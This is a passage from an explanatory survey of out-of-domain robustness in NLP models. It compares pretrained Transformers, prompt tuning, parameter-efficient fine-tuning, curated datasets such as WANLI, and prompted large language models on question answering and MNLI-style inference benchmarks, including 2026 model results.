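Researchers can change a model's size, its pretraining data, which parameters they train and which examples they train on. Comparing in-domain and out-of-domain scores helps show which of these choices improve transfer and which only make a model better overall.

### Pretrained Transformers and earlier models

BERT and RoBERTa are Transformers, neural networks that represent each word using all the other words in the text. In 2020, Hendrycks and colleagues compared such models with older ones on seven datasets. To create distribution shifts, they split some datasets by source, such as Yelp reviews by restaurant type and MNLI by genre, and paired SST-2's short extracts from film reviews with IMDb's full-length reviews.

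The older models either ignored word order or started from pretrained vectors for single words, such as word2vec and GloVe, and learned everything else from the task's training data. A pretrained Transformer starts with a whole network that has already learned to process sentences.

Each cell in the table gives the in-domain score, then the out-of-domain score. The first two rows give the correlation (times 100) between model and human ratings of how similar two sentences are, and the last two give accuracy on film reviews. The LSTM is a recurrent network that uses word2vec vectors.

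| Training data → test data | LSTM | BERT-base | BERT-large | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |

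The Transformers usually lost much less performance on out-of-domain data than the LSTM, and their higher in-domain scores do not fully explain this. When trained on IMDb, an LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 91.3% on IMDb, half a point below BERT-base, but 79.9% on SST-2, nearly eight points below BERT-base. SST-2 is also harder for the LSTM when it trains on SST-2, so it is fairer to compare each IMDb-trained model with the same kind of model trained on SST-2. By that measure, the LSTM lost 7.5 points and BERT-base lost 4.3, so pretraining still helped, but by less than the raw drops suggest.

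On ReCoRD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about news articles, pretrained models have no advantage. When tested on *Daily Mail* articles, each model trained on CNN articles came within two points of the same model trained on the *Daily Mail*, and DocQA, an older model, came as close as BERT-base did. The *Daily Mail* questions are harder, so DocQA trained on CNN lost 9.3 points of exact match on them and BERT-base lost 6.6, though RoBERTa gained 0.7.

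Comparisons across MNLI's genres don't show that pretraining improves transfer. The accuracy of four pretrained Transformers fine-tuned on telephone conversations changed by at most two points on letters and face-to-face conversations, but Williams and colleagues had already found very small drops with older models.

Hendrycks and colleagues also found that larger models were not always more robust. In all four rows of the table, BERT-large's score dropped at least as much as BERT-base's out of domain, to within a tenth of a point. BERT-large still had the higher out-of-domain score in three of the four rows, so it would usually be the better choice for new text. On HANS, however, Tu and colleagues found a nine-point advantage for BERT-large. A larger model may learn more from the rare counterexamples to a shortcut without being any less sensitive to a change in the source of the text.

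The type of pretraining seems to matter more. RoBERTa, which differs from BERT-large mainly in having more pretraining data and longer training, did better in every row. The amount of text cannot explain everything, since GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion words and word pieces, while BERT was pretrained on about 3 billion. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that the variety of the text and the pretraining task may also contribute. DistilBERT, a smaller model trained to imitate BERT, was often less robust than BERT, so compressing a model may reduce its robustness in ways that its in-domain score does not reflect.

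Pretraining also made models better at detecting unfamiliar text. Hendrycks and colleagues gave film-review classifiers text from other sources, such as newsgroup posts, and flagged any item on which the classifier's confidence was low. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the text from other sources, the LSTM wrongly flagged 92% of film reviews, BERT-large 31% and RoBERTa 43%. RoBERTa was worse than BERT-large at this detection task, although it performed better on text from new sources.

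### Prompt tuning

Ordinary fine-tuning can change every parameter of a pretrained model. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, tested whether changing far fewer would improve transfer. They used T5, a model that generates its answers as text. T5 first converts each piece of the input into a vector. Prompt tuning places extra vectors in front of these and trains only the extra ones. If X is the input, Y the correct answer, P the extra vectors, θ the model's parameters and θ_P the values in the extra vectors, training looks for

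$$\max_{\theta_P}\ \Pr\nolimits_{\theta;\theta_P}(Y \mid [P;X])$$

while θ stays frozen. The result is called a soft prompt, because it occupies the place of a written instruction but need not correspond to any words. In the largest T5, which has 11 billion parameters, a prompt of five vectors has only 20,480 trainable values. Lester and colleagues normally used 100 vectors. At this size, prompt tuning matched full fine-tuning on SuperGLUE, a harder successor to GLUE.

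They argue that a frozen model keeps its general knowledge of language and is less able to memorise one dataset's cues. To test this, they trained on SQuAD, chose checkpoints using SQuAD's validation data and tested on six of the MRQA datasets. The table gives the mean F1 and the standard deviation across runs.

| Test data | Full fine-tuning | Prompt tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 94.9 ± 0.2 | 94.8 ± 0.1 | −0.1 |
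| TextbookQA | 54.3 ± 3.7 | 66.8 ± 2.9 | +12.5 |
| BioASQ | 77.9 ± 0.4 | 79.1 ± 0.3 | +1.2 |
| RACE | 59.8 ± 0.6 | 60.7 ± 0.5 | +0.9 |
| RelationExtraction | 88.4 ± 0.1 | 88.8 ± 0.2 | +0.4 |
| DuoRC | 68.9 ± 0.7 | 67.7 ± 1.1 | −1.2 |
| DROP | 68.9 ± 1.7 | 67.1 ± 1.9 | −1.8 |

Prompt tuning gained an average of 2.0 points on the six out-of-domain datasets, but all of this came from TextbookQA, and it lost an average of 0.1 points on the other five. Lester and colleagues think the gains are larger when the domain is further from SQuAD's, which fits the results on textbooks and biomedical abstracts but not on DuoRC's film plots.

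TextbookQA may be a special case. It is also where Chen and Durrett's quite different method gained 13 points and where full fine-tuning results varied most between runs. Its long lessons may make scores unusually sensitive to how a model learned to search SQuAD's short paragraphs.

Lester and colleagues also tested transfer between the two paraphrase datasets in GLUE. After training on QQP's questions, prompt tuning scored 76.3% on MRPC's news sentences and full fine-tuning scored 73.1%. After training on MRPC, prompt tuning scored 75.4% on QQP and full fine-tuning 74.9%, a difference within the variation between runs. The version of T5 used in these tests had no labelled tasks in its pretraining, so it had not already seen labelled examples from either dataset.

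A model can learn shortcuts even when few of its parameters are trained. The soft prompt fitted SQuAD as well as full fine-tuning did, so it must have learned SQuAD's conventions about equally well. If the frozen model already represents word overlap or negation, a prompt could also teach it to rely on them. Guo and colleagues' NLI results suggest that prompt tuning has no general advantage. After training on MNLI, their prompt-tuned T5-large scored one to three points lower on SNLI and SICK than a fully fine-tuned BERT-base, which is a smaller and older model.

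### More than 350 question-answering models

A much larger comparison found no benefit from training fewer parameters. In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) tested over 350 models with 11 million to 175 billion parameters. They treated SQuAD as in-domain and 15 other datasets as out-of-domain, 11 from MRQA and the four new test sets from Miller and colleagues. They measured effective robustness, which is how far a model's out-of-domain score exceeds the score predicted by a trend fitted to fully fine-tuned models.

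Most differences between models changed effective robustness little. Fine-tuned models with different architectures followed the same trend. Among versions of BERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned on SQuAD, size was not strongly related to effective robustness, which agrees with the 2020 finding about performance drops. Two training methods designed to improve robustness, RXF and FreeLB, also did not raise models above the trend.

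The way researchers adapted a model to the task mattered more. Awadalla and colleagues found that models given only an instruction, or an instruction with a few SQuAD examples in the prompt, were well above the trend for fine-tuned models. Models fine-tuned on a few SQuAD questions to generate the answer as text were also well above it, but models fine-tuned on equally few questions with a new layer for choosing a span stayed near it. The new layer has to learn to mark an answer from scratch, whereas a model that writes its answer can use what it learned in pretraining.

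This advantage in effective robustness shrank when Awadalla and colleagues raised the number of SQuAD training examples for two GPT models from 16 to 1,024.

Awadalla and colleagues tested three parameter-efficient training methods: adapters (small trainable layers inserted into a frozen model), prefix tuning (trained vectors at every layer), and LoRA (small trained corrections to the model's weights). None was noticeably more or less robust than full fine-tuning, which seems to contradict the results for prompt tuning.

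They did not test prompt tuning itself, which changes much less of the model. Lester and colleagues report that it tunes under 0.01% of a large model's parameters, compared with 0.1–1% for prefix tuning. So prompt tuning could have a benefit that these other methods lack.

The two sets of results are closer than they look, because averaging can explain much of the disagreement. A gain of 12.5 points on TextbookQA adds only 0.8 points to an average over 15 datasets, and a difference that small would be hard to see among hundreds of models. The choice of measure cannot explain the disagreement. In the experiments by Lester and colleagues, both versions of T5 had almost the same SQuAD score, so any trend would predict almost the same out-of-domain score for both, and the difference in effective robustness would be about the same as the difference in F1. The evidence for prompt tuning is one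 large, unexplained gain and several small changes in both directions.

### Training on different examples

If a model learns a shortcut because its training data rarely contradict it, better data may help more than a new training method. Liu, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022), in *WANLI*, tried to collect more of MNLI's difficult patterns with the help of GPT-3, a large language model from OpenAI. They did this in four stages:

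1. Find ambiguous pairs. They fine-tuned RoBERTa-large on MNLI and kept the quarter of the training pairs on which its confidence in the correct label varied most between epochs. For each of these, they found four pairs with the same label that the model represented in a similar way.
2. Generate new pairs. They gave GPT-3 each group of five and asked for another pair like them. From a pair about a 5% chance of being free of defects and a 95% chance of having one, GPT-3 produced "1 percent of the seats were vacant" and "99 percent of the seats were occupied".
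3. Filter the results. They ran the saved checkpoints of RoBERTa on each new pair and kept the half on which its predictions varied most.
4. Have people label them. Two crowdworkers gave each pair a label, and could also revise or reject it.

For the third stage, they measured the variation for pair x as

$$\sigma(x) = \max_{y}\ \operatorname{sd}_{e}\big[p_e(y\mid x)\big]$$

where p_e(y|x) is the probability of label y after epoch e, and sd is the standard deviation over epochs. A pair scores highly if the model kept changing its mind about at least one label. Tu and colleagues found that models learn counterexamples to the word-overlap shortcut late, so counterexamples should be common among the pairs with high scores.

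The finished WANLI dataset has 107,885 pairs. RoBERTa-large did better on eight out-of-domain test sets after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, which is about four times larger. It improved by 11% on HANS and 9% on ANLI.

The HANS result probably does not come from a change in label frequencies, even though WANLI has few contradictions. HANS counts neutral and contradiction together as non-entailment, and these make up 63% of WANLI's training pairs, slightly less than MNLI's two-thirds. A model that had learned only how common each label is would predict non-entailment less often after training on WANLI than after training on MNLI, not more.

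WANLI is less reliable as a test set. When the two crowdworkers labeling a pair disagreed, Liu and colleagues picked one of their labels at random. They report a kappa of 0.60, which, given WANLI's label proportions, implies that the workers disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs. No model can predict a random choice between two labels more than half the time, so even an excellent one would score only about 88%. An MNLI-trained T5 scored 63% on WANLI, and some of its errors must be due to the randomly chosen labels.

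Another way to vary the training data is to combine existing datasets. In *MultiQA*, Talmor and Berant (2019) trained models on one or more of ten reading-comprehension datasets and tested them on the others. BERT generalised better after training on several datasets and needed fewer new examples to adapt to another one. MRQA's results also suggest that training on several datasets helps, although the benefit was much less consistent on Miller and colleagues' new test sets. Training on many datasets also makes it harder to find a test set that differs from all of them, and this is extremely difficult for today's language models.

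### BOSS and the first comparisons with prompted models

For BOSS, Yuan and colleagues chose one large, varied training dataset and three out-of-domain test sets for each of five tasks. They favoured test sets that were unlike the training data and hard for a fine-tuned model, and allowed at most one from each text source. The test sets for MNLI were ANLI, WANLI and ContractNLI (which uses whole contracts as premises), and those for SQuAD were AdversarialQA, NewsQA and SearchQA.

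They compared fine-tuned T5 models with two prompted OpenAI models, text-davinci-003 (2022) and gpt-3.5-turbo (2023). The first table gives accuracy for NLI, and the second F1 for question answering. "With examples" means the prompt contained a few examples from MNLI or SQuAD.

| Model | MNLI | ANLI | ContractNLI | WANLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 89.4 | 36.2 | 37.1 | 63.3 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 90.6 | 46.0 | 44.6 | 65.2 |
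| text-davinci-003, instruction only | 69.7 | 48.4 | 37.4 | 52.2 |
| text-davinci-003, with examples | 71.2 | 50.9 | 55.3 | 53.3 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 68.8 | 46.8 | 50.8 | 49.0 |

| Model | SQuAD | AdversarialQA | NewsQA | SearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 93.1 | 51.2 | 63.8 | 37.5 |
| T5-3B, fine-tuned | 94.4 | 57.5 | 66.4 | 34.8 |
| text-davinci-003, instruction only | 83.7 | 55.5 | 54.8 | 63.7 |
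| text-davinci-003, with examples | 82.3 | 57.6 | 54.8 | 69.6 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo, instruction only | 81.2 | 50.5 | 47.7 | 64.4 |

Yuan and colleagues conclude that fine-tuned models do better in-domain and that large language models with examples in the prompt do better out-of-domain. The second conclusion is too general for MNLI and SQuAD, because fine-tuned T5-3B beat text-davinci-003 by about 12 points on both WANLI and NewsQA and matched it on AdversarialQA.

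The prompted model's largest advantage, 35 points, was on SearchQA. SearchQA's questions come from *Jeopardy!*, so a large language model may know many of the answers without using the passage. The ContractNLI results are also hard to interpret, because LLaMA-7B, a small language model from Meta, got the highest score (68.2%) from an instruction alone, although its 32.8% on MNLI was no better than guessing.

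Yuan and colleagues' choice of test sets also favours the prompted models. They picked datasets on which a fine-tuned T5 did badly, without using the prompted models' scores, and then used the same T5 scores as the baseline. ANLI and AdversarialQA were also written to make fine-tuned models fail. A fairer comparison would use test sets chosen without looking at either kind of model's scores.

In the BOSS study, Yuan and colleagues varied the size of their T5 models, the number of training steps, the amount of data and the number of trainable parameters. Unusually, out-of-domain accuracy on NLI first fell as MNLI accuracy rose, then began to rise with it. They suggest that models first learn shortcuts such as word overlap and only later learn to ignore them, which fits what Tu and colleagues found on HANS. The pattern is less convincing for ANLI, where scores ranged only from about 28% to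 38%, and Yuan and colleagues removed outlying points by hand before fitting the curves.

### What in-domain means for a prompted model

A model that receives only an instruction has no source dataset, so no test data are clearly in-domain for it. SQuAD and NewsQA may both be new to it, or its developers may have trained it on both. Putting five SQuAD questions in the prompt makes SQuAD the source in a weak sense, but a model can learn far less about the dataset from five questions than from the 87,599 in its training set.

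This changes the meaning of effective robustness. Suppose a fine-tuned model and a prompted model read equally well and have the same score on out-of-domain data. The fine-tuned model scores δ points higher on SQuAD, because it has learned where SQuAD's annotators start and end their answers. If the fine-tuned model lies exactly on a trend with slope m, the prompted model's effective robustness is

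$$\rho = m\,\delta$$

If the slope is 0.8 and the prompted model scores 10 points lower on SQuAD than the other model, it would appear to have 8 points of effective robustness, although it is no better on any new dataset. Consistent with this, Awadalla and colleagues' best model on SQuAD scored over 10 points higher there than the best model with examples in its prompt, but did about as well out-of-domain. The fall in effective robustness with more training examples could also come partly from higher SQuAD scores rather than lower scores elsewhere.

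Prompting with examples from the target dataset gives some direct evidence that dataset conventions affect question-answering scores. When Yuan and colleagues replaced the SQuAD examples in gpt-3.5-turbo's prompt with NewsQA examples, its F1 on NewsQA rose from 50.4 to 56.6. With AdversarialQA examples, its score on that dataset rose from 50.8 to 54.3. A few examples are unlikely to improve a model's reading comprehension, but the model can learn from them how long the answers should be. On NLI, examples from the target dataset made almost no difference.

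A model tested "zero-shot" may already have been trained on many labelled tasks. T0-3B, for example, is a version of T5 that its developers trained on many such tasks, written as instructions. It scored 80.8 F1 on SQuAD without any examples, compared with 46.6 for T5-3B. On MNLI, the difference was only 9 points. Such scores depend on how similar the developers' training tasks are to the test.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis checked BioASQ for contamination by comparing recent factual questions with older ones. Without the passages, the models kept a similar share of their performance on both, so they are unlikely to be answering from memorised test items. They could still have learned the underlying medical facts from older publications.

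### MNLI scores in 2026

By 2026, some prompted models had caught up with fine-tuned ones on MNLI, while others were far behind. The table gives accuracies from Talman and Chatzikyriakidis, who queried the hosted models in November 2026. RoBERTa is the base version, fine-tuned on MNLI for the first column and on RTE for the second. The last two columns cover the new pairs the researchers made from recent Wikipedia text.

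| Model | MNLI | RTE | New pairs, MNLI style | New pairs, cue-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa (fine-tuned) | 87.8 | 70.8 | – | – |
| OLMo 3 32B | 89.3 | 90.6 | 99.4 | 98.0 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 88.9 | 91.3 | 100.0 | 97.3 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 88.8 | 87.0 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| GPT-4o | 81.5 | 80.1 | 98.2 | 94.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 80.7 | 85.6 | 98.2 | 93.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 74.2 | 88.5 | 99.4 | 96.6 |
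| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 71.8 | 88.8 | 98.2 | 93.9 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 67.2 | 80.9 | 98.8 | 98.0 |

Grok 4.7's MNLI score comes from only 400 pairs, so it has a standard error of about 2 points. The columns are not strictly comparable because the MNLI scores are not corrected for a model's preference for one answer, while the scores on the new pairs are corrected wherever the model returned answer scores.

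For Muse Glimmer, that preference explains most of the low score. It gave the same answer to 63% of the MNLI pairs, but no label is correct for more than about 35%. At least 28% of its answers therefore had to be wrong, which limits its accuracy to about 72%. Its corrected accuracy can be worked out from the experiment with nouns removed. The removal cost 25.7 points of corrected accuracy and left 47% of the above-chance performance, so the 25.7 points are the missing 53%. Its corrected accuracy on complete MNLI pairs was then

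$$33.3 + \frac{25.7}{0.53} \approx 82\%$$

or about 15 points above the score in the table. DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave one answer to 52% of the pairs, so the same preference cost it at least 17 points. It cannot explain GPT-4o's result. GPT-4o's most common answer covered 38% of the pairs, and the same calculation gives a corrected accuracy of about 81%, almost exactly its raw score.

Doubtful labels in MNLI limit accuracy to perhaps 94%, so they could account for a good part of the errors of OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8. But all the models are scored against the same labels, so label noise can't explain why Qwen3.8 scores 17 points higher than Grok 4.7.

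A difference in labeling conventions better explains Grok 4.7's MNLI score. It scored higher on ANLI (77.9%) than on MNLI, even though ANLI is much harder for the other models. It was also among the best on RTE, which does not require a model to separate neutral from contradiction. MNLI's annotators assumed that both sentences described one situation, and they often counted a likely conclusion as entailed. A model that reasons about each pair may apply a stricter standard and label more pairs neutral. A breakdown of its errors by label would test this, but Talman and Chatzikyriakidis do not report one.

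Prompt wording can matter as much as pretraining or training method. Min and colleagues reported 91% for GPT-4o on the same MNLI development set, nearly ten points above its score here. That difference is larger than BERT's target drop from SNLI to MNLI. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis warn that a different prompt could have given different scores. The model itself may also have differed, because providers can change a hosted model without changing its name.

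OLMo 3 and Qwen3.8 matched RoBERTa without any fine-tuning by the evaluators. They may have already learned MNLI's conventions during training, since developers sometimes mix labelled tasks into pretraining, as T5's developers did with MNLI. The search of OLMo 2's pretraining data found very few long MNLI hypotheses. This is evidence against that explanation for OLMo 3, but doesn't rule it out because OLMo 3 was trained on different data.

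Talman and Chatzikyriakidis removed every pair with a disputed label from the new MNLI-style set, so scores of 98–100% on it do not show that the models have solved the task and miss MNLI pairs only because the MNLI labels are wrong. Before the filtering, the volunteers' labels matched the intended ones for 85.6% of the generated pairs they labelled. A model that was right on 98% of those matching pairs and half of the others would score about 91% without the filter, close to the best MNLI scores in the table.

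Such a filter can raise scores substantially on MNLI itself. In 2019, BERT-large already scored 96.4% on matched pairs with unanimous labels, nearly ten points above its overall score. A score near 100% on filtered pairs therefore does not require a model from 2026.

The new pairs also suit prompted models for other reasons. Language models wrote the hypotheses, which may have made the labels more obvious than if crowdworkers had written them. The volunteers' instructions defined entailment as what must be true, given only the premise, and contradiction as what must be false. These definitions are close to the ordinary meanings of the words in the prompt, so a model does not need to have learned MNLI's looser conventions. Running the fine-tuned RoBERTa on the new pairs would help show how much of the improvement comes from easier items and how much from clearer labels.

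Adding examples to the prompt could show whether a model makes errors because it does not know MNLI's conventions or because it lacks skill. Five MNLI examples made no difference to OLMo 3 7B, which scored 88.3% without them and 88.4% with them after correction. OLMo 3 32B went from 90.8% to 89.0%. Both models were already close to the limit set by MNLI's labels. The same test would be much more informative for GPT-4o and Grok 4.7, whose scores leave more room for improvement.
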